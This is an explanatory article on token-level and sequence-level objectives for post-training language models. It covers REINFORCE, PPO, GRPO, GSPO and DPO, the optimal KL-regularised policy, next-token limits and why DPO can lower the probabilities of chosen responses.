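# Token-level and sequence-level training objectives for reasoning and multi-criteria values in language models

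## What do "token-level" and "sequence-level" mean in training?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then adjust it to follow instructions, reason correctly and behave as people want, a phase called post-training. Every post-training method needs an objective, a number that training raises (or lowers, if it is a loss) by changing the network's parameters. Researchers sort these objectives into "token-level" and "sequence-level". People and automatic checkers usually judge a complete response, but training can only change the probabilities of single tokens. Researchers disagree about whether changing those probabilities can instil properties that only a complete response has, such as a valid argument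 or a balance between several values. They disagree partly because different papers use the two labels for different things.

### From token probabilities to a response

Seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything the model wrote before that position. For a response of $T$ tokens, the chain rule of probability multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it:

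$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_{<2})\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

A three-token response with next-token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Nearly every objective below contains that sum.

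The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning. It takes a prompt with a model answer, often one that a person wrote, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls supervised fine-tuning a per-token update and contrasts it with methods that tune the model at the level of the response. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the token log-probabilities in the loss add up to the log-probability of the complete demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning is also token-level in the sense that it gives every token of the demonstration the same weight, whatever its role in the answer, and does not evaluate the model's own outputs.

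A small example shows what such training might miss. Suppose a model answers a question about a railway timetable like this:

1. Every train that stops at Elm is a local.
2. The 9:15 stops at Elm.
3. The 9:15 reaches the coast in under an hour.
4. No local reaches the coast in under an hour.
5. So at least one train that stops at Elm is not a local.

Lines 2 to 5 make a valid argument on their own, but the last line contradicts the first. Changing "Every" to "Almost every" would make the answer consistent. Consistency here is a global dependency, a property that depends on how distant parts of a response fit together, so it can't be judged from any single line.

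### Rewards, preference pairs and the reference model

To train a model on its own responses, developers need a score for each response, called the reward $R(x,y)$. In mathematics and programming, a checker can assign this reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. This is called an outcome reward, whereas process rewards score each intermediate step.

Where no program can check quality, developers collect preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, of which a person or another model marks one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a score $r$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

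$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so the scores have no natural zero. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that developers fit to the pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, the network computes one number from its internal state at the last token. Each pair provides one bit of information about two whole texts and doesn't show which sentence determined the preference. That bit is also noisy, since researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time in Anthropic's 2022 study of this kind of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*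 (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024).

Because a reward model is a proxy for what people want, a policy that chases its score too hard can end up with high scores and poor text. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

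The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. By the chain rule, this log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, and Lambert describes three ways of applying it as a penalty. One algorithm subtracts the sum from the response's reward, another subtracts each token's term from that token's reward, and a third adds it to the loss as a separate per-token term. Many recent recipes for training on checkable reasoning problems omit the penalty.

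### One reward, many tokens

The expected reward is an average over all possible responses, far too many to list. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates its gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) from samples. For one prompt, write the objective as a sum and differentiate it:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

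The reward does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probability needs differentiating. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the policy itself samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Up to here the response is a single object with a single reward. Now put in the chain rule:

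$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Treating each token as a separate action and giving each the full reward of the response produces the same gradient. The match is exact as long as training is on-policy, meaning that the samples come from the current policy. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) observes that mainstream algorithms pair a reward for the whole response with a token-level objective, and that this mismatch has raised doubts about their soundness. The derivation shows that the pairing is sound when training is on-policy.

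In practice, one subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the difference is called the advantage. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so a constant times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. Suppose the model gives four answers to the railway question, one consistent (reward 1) and three contradictory (reward 0), and each answer's baseline is the mean reward of the other three. The consistent answer then has an advantage of 1, and each contradictory answer has an advantage of $-\tfrac13$. Every token of a contradictory answer receives that $-\tfrac13$, including those in "The 9:15 stops at Elm", which has nothing wrong with it.

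This credit assignment is crude on a single sample but sounder on average. If the choice of token at a position doesn't affect the expected reward, the updates to the probabilities of the possible tokens there cancel on average, for the same reason that the baseline drops out. The updates that remain are for choices that matter, such as "Every" versus "Almost every". They are noisy because the cancellation is never perfect in a finite batch. In principle, a model can therefore learn a global dependency through token probabilities from a reward for the whole response, though it may need a great many samples.

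Sequence-level training is older than large language models. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to predict the next token, then tuned them with REINFORCE, using the score that evaluators give a whole translation or summary as the reward. According to Wang and colleagues, this could beat next-token training alone in both translation and summarization.

### Five choices that have a level

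Any of these methods involves up to five separate choices, and a designer can make each of them by token or by response:

- what the person or checker judges;
- where the credit goes, that is, whether all tokens of a response share one advantage;
- where the method corrects for off-policy samples, which come from an older or different model, by means of an importance ratio (the probability under the current policy divided by that under the sampling policy);
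- where it applies clipping, the rule that limits an update once that ratio leaves a set range;
- how it averages losses over tokens and responses.

The table lists five common methods. RLOO is REINFORCE with the baseline from the railway example. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the value model, to estimate an advantage for each token. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops that network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSPO, which applies GRPO's ratio and clipping to the whole response rather than to each token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference model.

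| Method | Judgement | Credit | Off-policy correction | Clipping | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | response | response | none | none | sum over tokens, mean over responses |
| PPO | response | token | token | token | mean within each response, then across responses |
| GRPO | response | response | token | token | mean within each response, then across responses |
| GSPO | response | response | response | response | mean within each response, then across responses |
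| DPO | pair of responses | response | none | none | sum over tokens, mean over pairs |

Only the judgement column has the same entry in every row. GRPO is sequence-level in two columns and token-level in two others, so a paper can correctly give it either label. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by whether an action is a token or a complete response, which makes PPO and GRPO token-level and RLOO and GSPO sequence-level. But the derivation above shows that, for a single response and on-policy samples, this choice of action does not by itself change the gradient.

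DPO is also described in two ways, both of which fit its formula. Wang and colleagues write the gradient of each method as a sum over tokens, where each token has a coefficient that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that token's probability. In DPO, all tokens of the chosen response share one positive coefficient and all tokens of the rejected response share one negative coefficient, so they call the method response-level. Other papers call DPO local because its loss depends on a response only through the sum of its token log-probabilities.

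The correction and clipping columns matter only off-policy. When the current policy has just produced the samples, every importance ratio equals 1, whether computed by token or by response, and there is nothing to clip. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that, off-policy, the two kinds of correction give unbiased gradients of two different objectives. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that token-level ratios miss dependencies spanning several steps. That argument may hold off-policy, but it cannot explain why a model trained on-policy fails to learn that line 5 contradicts line 1, because the ratios all equal 1 in that case.

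The method of averaging token losses changes what the model learns. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of $+1$, and a wrong one has 900 tokens and an advantage of $-1$. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives the wrong answer 90% of the weight. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives each answer half the weight, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

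The REINFORCE gradient has a plain sum over tokens. Averaging over all tokens in a batch only rescales that sum, but dividing by the length of each response gives the gradient for a different objective, in which each response's advantage is divided by its length. This rewards short correct answers the most and penalizes long wrong answers the least. *Part I* (2025), an empirical comparison of training tricks for reasoning, describes this drift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly says that token averaging keeps long responses from dominating the gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that long responses do dominate under token averaging.

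Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on two sets of math problems, kept everything else fixed and averaged accuracy over six reasoning and coding benchmarks. At the best point of each run, token averaging led in three of the four pairings of model and data, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, and trailed by 0.7 in the fourth. At the last training step, averaging by response led in three of the four, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Their compromise averages over tokens separately within the better and the worse responses, then weights the two groups by their number of responses. It had the highest peak accuracy in only two of the four pairings, a weaker result than the abstract's "consistently" suggests. The averaging rule alone can therefore change accuracy by a point or two, so when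 an experiment changes both the objective and the averaging rule, a gain of that size cannot be attributed to the objective.

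## Can next-token probabilities carry dependencies across a whole response?

As the REINFORCE derivation showed, a reward for the whole response can change the probabilities of single tokens. A model can learn a global dependency this way only if some set of next-token probabilities produces it, a network can compute those probabilities from the prompt and the tokens so far, and training finds them. Critics of next-token models often fail to distinguish these three conditions. Suitable probabilities always exist, but computing them is infeasible for some very hard problems, and training can fail to find them even for easy ones.

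### The best policy, token by token

Take the objective from the previous section, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model. The policy that maximises it has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, times a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check that this is the maximum, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

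$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match, so no other policy does as well.

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives probabilities for complete responses, whereas a language model needs them for the next token. The soft value function $V$ supplies the link by scoring an unfinished response:

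$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. Once the response is complete, $V$ is just its reward. The optimal next-token probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{V(x,y_{\le t})-V(x,y_{<t})}{\beta}\Big).$$

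When these probabilities are multiplied over all positions, every intermediate value of $V$ cancels, which leaves the formula for $\pi^*(y\mid x)$. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves the correspondence for $\beta=1$ and identifies it as a special case of the soft Bellman equation, a standard result in reinforcement learning that relates the value of a choice to the choices available after it.

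Suppose a response has two tokens, each either Y or N, the reference model gives all four possible responses equal probability, and $\beta=1$.

| Response | Reward | $e^{R}$ | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 |
| YN | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 |
| NY | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |
| NN | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |

Responses that start with Y have 8.39 of the total weight of 13.83, so the optimal probability of Y as the first token is 0.607. The soft value $V$ gives the same probability, since it is 1.24 before the first token and 1.43 after Y, and $0.5\times e^{1.43-1.24}$ is about 0.607. After Y, the optimal probability of a second Y is 0.881.

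The average reward is 1 after either first token, so a method that used only averages would leave the first choice at 50–50. $V$ is higher after Y because the policy can then choose the better continuation. As $\beta$ shrinks, $V$ moves from the average reward towards the best reward, so the probability of Y falls to 0.530 at $\beta=2$ and rises to 0.790 at $\beta=0.5$.

The railway answer works the same way. Suppose the reference model later contradicts itself in 80% of answers that begin "Every train" and 10% of those that begin "Almost every train". With a reward of 1 for consistency, 0 for contradiction and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of "Almost every" over "Every" by about three. The probabilities of the first words change because of a contradiction that could appear four lines later.

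This derivation holds whatever $R$ measures, so $R$ can score the balance between several values as well as the validity of an argument. Preference training that aims at this optimum, such as direct preference optimisation, therefore has a target defined over whole responses, even though the model writes one token at a time. However, the optimal policy may still rarely produce a good response. If the only good response has a reference probability of one in a million, a reward of 1 against 0 for everything else, and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy writes it only about 2% of the time. The drift penalty causes this, and a loss defined on whole responses with the same penalty would have the same problem.

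### What it costs to look ahead

Language models are locally normalised: at each position, the network's scores for the possible next tokens become probabilities that sum to 1. A globally normalised model scores complete responses and divides once, by the total over all of them. Researchers usually write such a score as an energy $E$, where low energy means high probability, and call the result an energy-based model:

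$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Any next-token model is also an energy-based model whose energy is minus the log-probability of the response. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that an energy is often a simpler way to describe a distribution, but drawing samples from it takes much more computation.

The two-token example shows which calculation becomes difficult in longer responses. Suppose a designer uses the rewards only to choose the second token and leaves the first at 50–50. Every step is properly normalised, and the second token's probabilities given the first are still correct, but YY now has probability 0.440 instead of 0.534. Calculating the correct probabilities for the first token requires the total weight of everything that could follow. With two tokens, that means adding four numbers. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text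 Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), which used continuations of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,096, the same sum would have about $10^{188}$ terms.

Deng and colleagues' model has the same form as the optimal policy above. It multiplies a fixed language model's probability for a passage by $e^{-E}$, where a second network computes $E$ from the whole passage. They trained that network to distinguish human-written passages from the language model's, which avoids computing $Z$. To generate text, they drew several continuations from the language model and picked one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-E}$.

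They report that their combined model predicted held-out text from books and news articles better than locally normalised models did, and human raters preferred its passages. The comparison included an ordinary next-token model as large as both networks together, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Their language model had evidently missed regularities that a scorer of whole passages could detect. But better training might have narrowed that gap, and dependencies across 40 tokens are short compared with those in a long argument.

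Other designs try to make the network itself account for future tokens. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) lets a Transformer, the standard language-model architecture, attend to hypothetical continuations before it predicts the next token. The paper reports that this model outperforms larger ordinary Transformers on several tasks. *OpenEBFM* (2026) gives a single Transformer two output layers, one for an energy and one for tokens.

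An ordinary language model has to estimate $V$ implicitly, using only the text so far. Blondel and colleagues bound the effect of errors in this estimate. If no next-token score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the divergence between the ideal and actual distributions over responses is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum length. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.02 for ten tokens and 2 for a thousand. The true divergence may be far smaller, but the guarantee weakens as the maximum length grows.

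Blondel and colleagues also trained energy-based and next-token models on synthetic languages small enough to compute $Z$ exactly. Both reached the same minimum loss at nearly the same speed, even though the energy-based model could use the whole sequence at once and the next-token model could use only the earlier tokens. This result supports the theory at toy scale but provides little evidence about long responses, for which they acknowledge that $V$ may be much harder to learn than the reward itself.

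### Problems where checking is easy and writing is hard

For some problems, no efficient next-token model can compute the right probabilities. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves this with strings made of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables. A string is valid only if the values make the formula true. A short program can check a complete string by plugging in the values.

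A next-token model has a harder task. At the end of the formula, it must give "true" a probability above zero for the first variable exactly when some valid solution sets that variable to true. Lin and colleagues show how to rewrite any formula so that this probability reveals whether the original has a solution. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

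The proof assumes that no such method exists, even with a moderately sized table of precomputed hints for each input length (formally, that NP is not contained in P/poly). If so, no model whose size and computing time per token grow only polynomially can get these probabilities right at every length. More training data doesn't help, and the model can't even approximate the probabilities to within a constant factor.

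The theorem concerns the hardest cases as inputs grow without limit, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most quickly checkable languages share the problem. A five-line answer about trains is far from this limit. The result also doesn't favour sequence-level losses, because a reward for correct solutions defines an optimal policy that no efficient next-token model can match on every formula, whichever loss trains it. An energy-based model could score each proposed solution but would have no quick way to find one.

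Lin and colleagues identify one way around this limit, which is to let the model write hidden symbols before the visible text. The model can then write a solution first and a formula to fit it afterward. Hidden symbols after the text add no power. Hidden symbols before the text help less when a user supplies the formula, because a polynomial-length chain of reasoning is still a polynomial-time computation, and the assumption rules out solving every formula in polynomial time. On ordinary problems, though, writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation before it answers.

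Even if training has found perfect next-token probabilities, picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely response, which is a failure of search. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, and starts with B 40% of the time and then uses one ending 90% of the time. Picking the most likely token at each step produces a response that starts with A and has probability 0.30, while the most likely response starts with B and has probability 0.36. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most probable complete sequence can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

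### An easy task that training fails to teach

The best-known evidence against next-token training comes from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), in which Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for cases where training never produces a good next-token predictor. They set aside the popular objection that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token response contains an error about 87% of the time. But a model with that error rate already predicts each token well, and a procedure that checks and backtracks might correct its mistakes.

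The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Several arms lead out from a central node, and the goal is the node at the end of one arm. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the start (the centre) and the goal. The correct response lists the nodes from start to goal. The path is easy to find by working back from the goal, since only one arm ends there.

The experiment went as follows:

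1. They generated 200,000 graphs for each experiment, with random numbers as node labels. Within an experiment, training and test graphs had the same number of arms and the same arm length.
2. They trained a small Transformer and a Mamba model (a different, recurrent architecture) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model from 2019. The loss was the standard one, in which the model predicts each node of the correct path from the true nodes before it.
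3. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs. On new graphs, accuracy was about $1/d$ for $d$ arms, which is what a random choice of arm would give: 50% with two arms, 20% with five.
4. To locate the failure, they gave the trained models a randomly chosen first node. The models then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many arms. Left to choose the first node themselves, they were right about $1/d$ of the time.

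Bachmann and Nagarajan call the cause a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his trainer's cues. During training, the model always has the true previous node as input, so it can predict every node after the first by looking up one connection. This soon reduces the loss to almost nothing. Only the first node still requires the model to trace the path back from the goal, and the later nodes no longer provide any signal for learning the intermediate steps of that search. They prove that, under some assumptions, learning from the first node alone takes time exponential in the length of the path.

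Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. The first replaced the true nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. In most settings the models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs they fit it and also solved new cases, and GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones. The second change had the models write the path backwards, from goal to start. Every step became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. The architectures could therefore do the computation, but whether ordinary training taught it depended on the order of the tokens.

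Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a next-token model can represent any distribution over sequences, but they criticize what training finds. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, a survey by Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), instead cites their work as an argument that the chain rule itself can break down.

Blondel and colleagues reply that the next-token loss is sound at its minimum, where the model accounts for everything that could follow, and that the difficulty is reaching that minimum. They cite Frydenlund's 2024 study of the same task as evidence that the models overfit to spurious patterns under weak supervision. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A model that minimised the loss over all possible graphs would choose the right first node, but the trained models had fitted 200,000 examples without learning the rule, and a guarantee about ideal minimisation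 does not help when the data set is finite. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues continue the search for a better objective in *Thinking into the Future* (2026). They propose a method called latent lookahead, arguing that next-token training makes a model commit to one choice at every step.

The path-finding result is direct evidence about supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, because Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only supervised training on correct answers. Training on rewards differs in one helpful way, since the model writes its own path and gets a lower reward when the first node is wrong. But if the model has already learned to follow connections, it reaches the goal exactly when its first node is right, so the reward shows only whether that node was correct. The supervised data already included the correct node, and the model still failed to learn the rule for choosing it. With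 a reward for the whole response instead of a token-level loss, the model would thus still face the hard step of learning to choose the first node.

Letting the model reason before it answers should help more. A model that wrote out the backward path as working, and then the answer, would face only easy steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their task withholds this working. Their experiment doesn't address whether a reward for the final answer would lead a model to discover it. They also conjecture that ordinary training produces contrived stories, because a model can learn to write an ending from the text before it without learning to plan the plot.

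### Signs of planning inside trained models

If next-token training never taught models to look ahead, their internal states should contain little about later text. Future Lens, a 2023 study described by Wyatt and colleagues, trained simple linear predictors, known as probes, on the internal states of GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters. The probes could predict two or three tokens ahead from a state in the middle layers. This does not prove that Transformers build multi-step plans, although Wyatt and colleagues take it as proof. After "New York", a probe might predict "City" and the comma after it because the phrase is common. Even when a probe can read information from a state, the model may not use that information.

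Changing the internal state and watching the output is a stronger test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. In one couplet, internal features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead, which showed that a word the model had yet to write was already influencing the words before it.

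A rhyme at the end of a line is a much simpler dependency than consistency across a long argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through both next-token training and post-training, so it is unclear from the experiment which stage produced its ability to plan. To determine whether preference training produced it, researchers would have to run the same intervention on the model before and after that stage.

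## What does direct preference optimisation score, and why can it fail on reasoning?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the optimal policy described in the previous section, but it trains on a finite set of preference pairs. It gives each response in a pair a single score, summed over the response's tokens, and training constrains only the difference between the two scores. A model can therefore fit the pairs increasingly well while the correct solutions in them become less likely.

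### From preferences to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and solved it for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, but since it depends only on the prompt, it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative log of the preference probability gives the loss for one pair:

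$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

The loss compares two scores of the same form, known as implicit rewards. By the chain rule, each is a sum of token log-ratios:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

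With $\beta=0.1$, doubling a token's probability during training adds 0.07 to the response's score, and halving it subtracts 0.07. The score measures how much more likely training has made the response, so every response starts at zero.

The gradient shows what one update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

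The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, so pairs the model already ranks correctly count for less. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. Within a pair, all tokens of a response get the same push, upward if the response was chosen and downward if it was rejected.

They also proved, under mild assumptions, that an implicit reward can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. The form of the score therefore does not exclude a global dependency. However, the proof does not show that training finds the right policy. Their experiments tested models of up to six billion parameters on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, not on multi-step reasoning.

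### Reading the score token by token

The derivation above treats a complete response as one choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach the same loss by treating each token as a choice. In their version, each token earns a reward $r_t$, and people's preferences depend on the sum of these rewards. At the optimum,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r_t+V_t-V_{t-1},$$

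where $V_t$ is the soft value of the rewards still to come after token $t$. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel as before, and the value at the prompt is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels too.

In the previous section's two-token example, where only complete responses earn a reward, an opening Y scores 0.19 under the optimal policy. The next token scores 0.57 if it is Y and −1.43 if it is N. These credits are sensible because Y was a good start and N after it lost that advantage.

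They prove that token log-ratios can represent every class of token-level rewards consistent with the preference model. Two rewards belong to the same class if they differ only by $\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the text so far that equals zero once the response ends. Such a shift moves credit between tokens but changes neither the optimal policy nor any preference between responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore represent token-by-token feedback, although its labels apply to whole responses.

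To test whether a trained model assigns credit sensibly, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B and a set of Reddit posts with summaries. In one post, the writer had named a salary range of \$38,000 to \$45,000 at an interview and was offered \$38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers added two errors to a correct summary, an offer of \$250,000 and a management position. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, the erroneous tokens stood out, while most others kept similar scores. They describe this as a qualitative observation that calls for a large-scale study. Anyone who has read the post can also spot each error immediately, unlike a faulty premise that causes trouble only several lines later.

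They also tested what their theory implies for search. If log-ratios act as rewards, then searching for a more probable response under the trained policy is also searching for one with a higher reward. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step. On 256 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 comparing the output with the preferred human summary, five beams improved the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. The gain fits the theory but is weak evidence for token-level credit, since beam search has long helped translation models that had no preference training.

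Even so, *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies DPO to writing database queries, cites 2024 work by Rafailov and colleagues as evidence that DPO can distribute the reward to key tokens.

### What the pairs leave open

For each preference pair, the loss depends on the difference between the two responses' summed token log-ratios, not on how each sum is divided among tokens. For example, if the chosen response has two tokens whose log-ratios add up to 2, the loss is the same whether they are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1.

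More comparisons narrow down how the sum is divided among tokens. If the data ranked every possible response to a prompt, with enough labels to estimate each preference probability, the sums would determine the whole policy and therefore each token's log-ratio. Real data sets typically have two responses per prompt, so the division depends mostly on how the network generalises from other prompts. If a token appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, its updates roughly cancel, while a token that appears mainly in rejected responses loses probability. This may be why the implausible salary stood out. Such generalisation works less well for a word like "Every", which is harmless in most answers and wrong only in combination with a later line.

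Even unlimited comparisons between complete answers can't reveal how a person would assign credit to each token. In the timetable example, 80% of answers that begin "Every train" end in a contradiction. One scheme gives −1 to the line that completes the contradiction. Another gives −0.8 to "Every", then −0.2 to a contradictory ending or +0.8 to a consistent one. Both total −1 for a contradictory answer and 0 for a consistent one, so preferences between complete answers can't distinguish them. DPO's optimal log-ratios resemble the second scheme, because they measure how each token changes the likely quality of the complete response. That suits training, but a token with a low score isn't necessarily where the error is.

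*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO's implicit reward model with a standard, explicit one. The two can share the same language model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implicit model relied more on superficial token-level cues and often generalised worse, especially when the wording changed. This is compatible with the theorem about what token log-ratios can represent, because the finding concerns what training produces. DPO may therefore learn the typical wording of good answers rather than whether their arguments are valid.

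### How both probabilities can fall

The loss also leaves open whether the chosen response becomes more likely. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −12. Training that widens the gap by 4 reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.513, however the gap widens:

| Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Loss | Probability of the chosen response |
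|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | 0.693 | starting point |
| −6 | −12 | 0.513 | 55 times higher |
| −10 | −16 | 0.513 | unchanged |
| −14 | −20 | 0.513 | 55 times lower |

In the last row, the chosen response has lost 4 units of log-probability, a factor of $e^4\approx55$, and the rejected response has lost 8. DPO scores this the same as the row in which the chosen response gained. The two exact strings started with only about 0.005% of the total probability between them, so their own loss hardly matters. But other good responses that share tokens with them can also become less likely, while the probability moves to responses that nobody compared.

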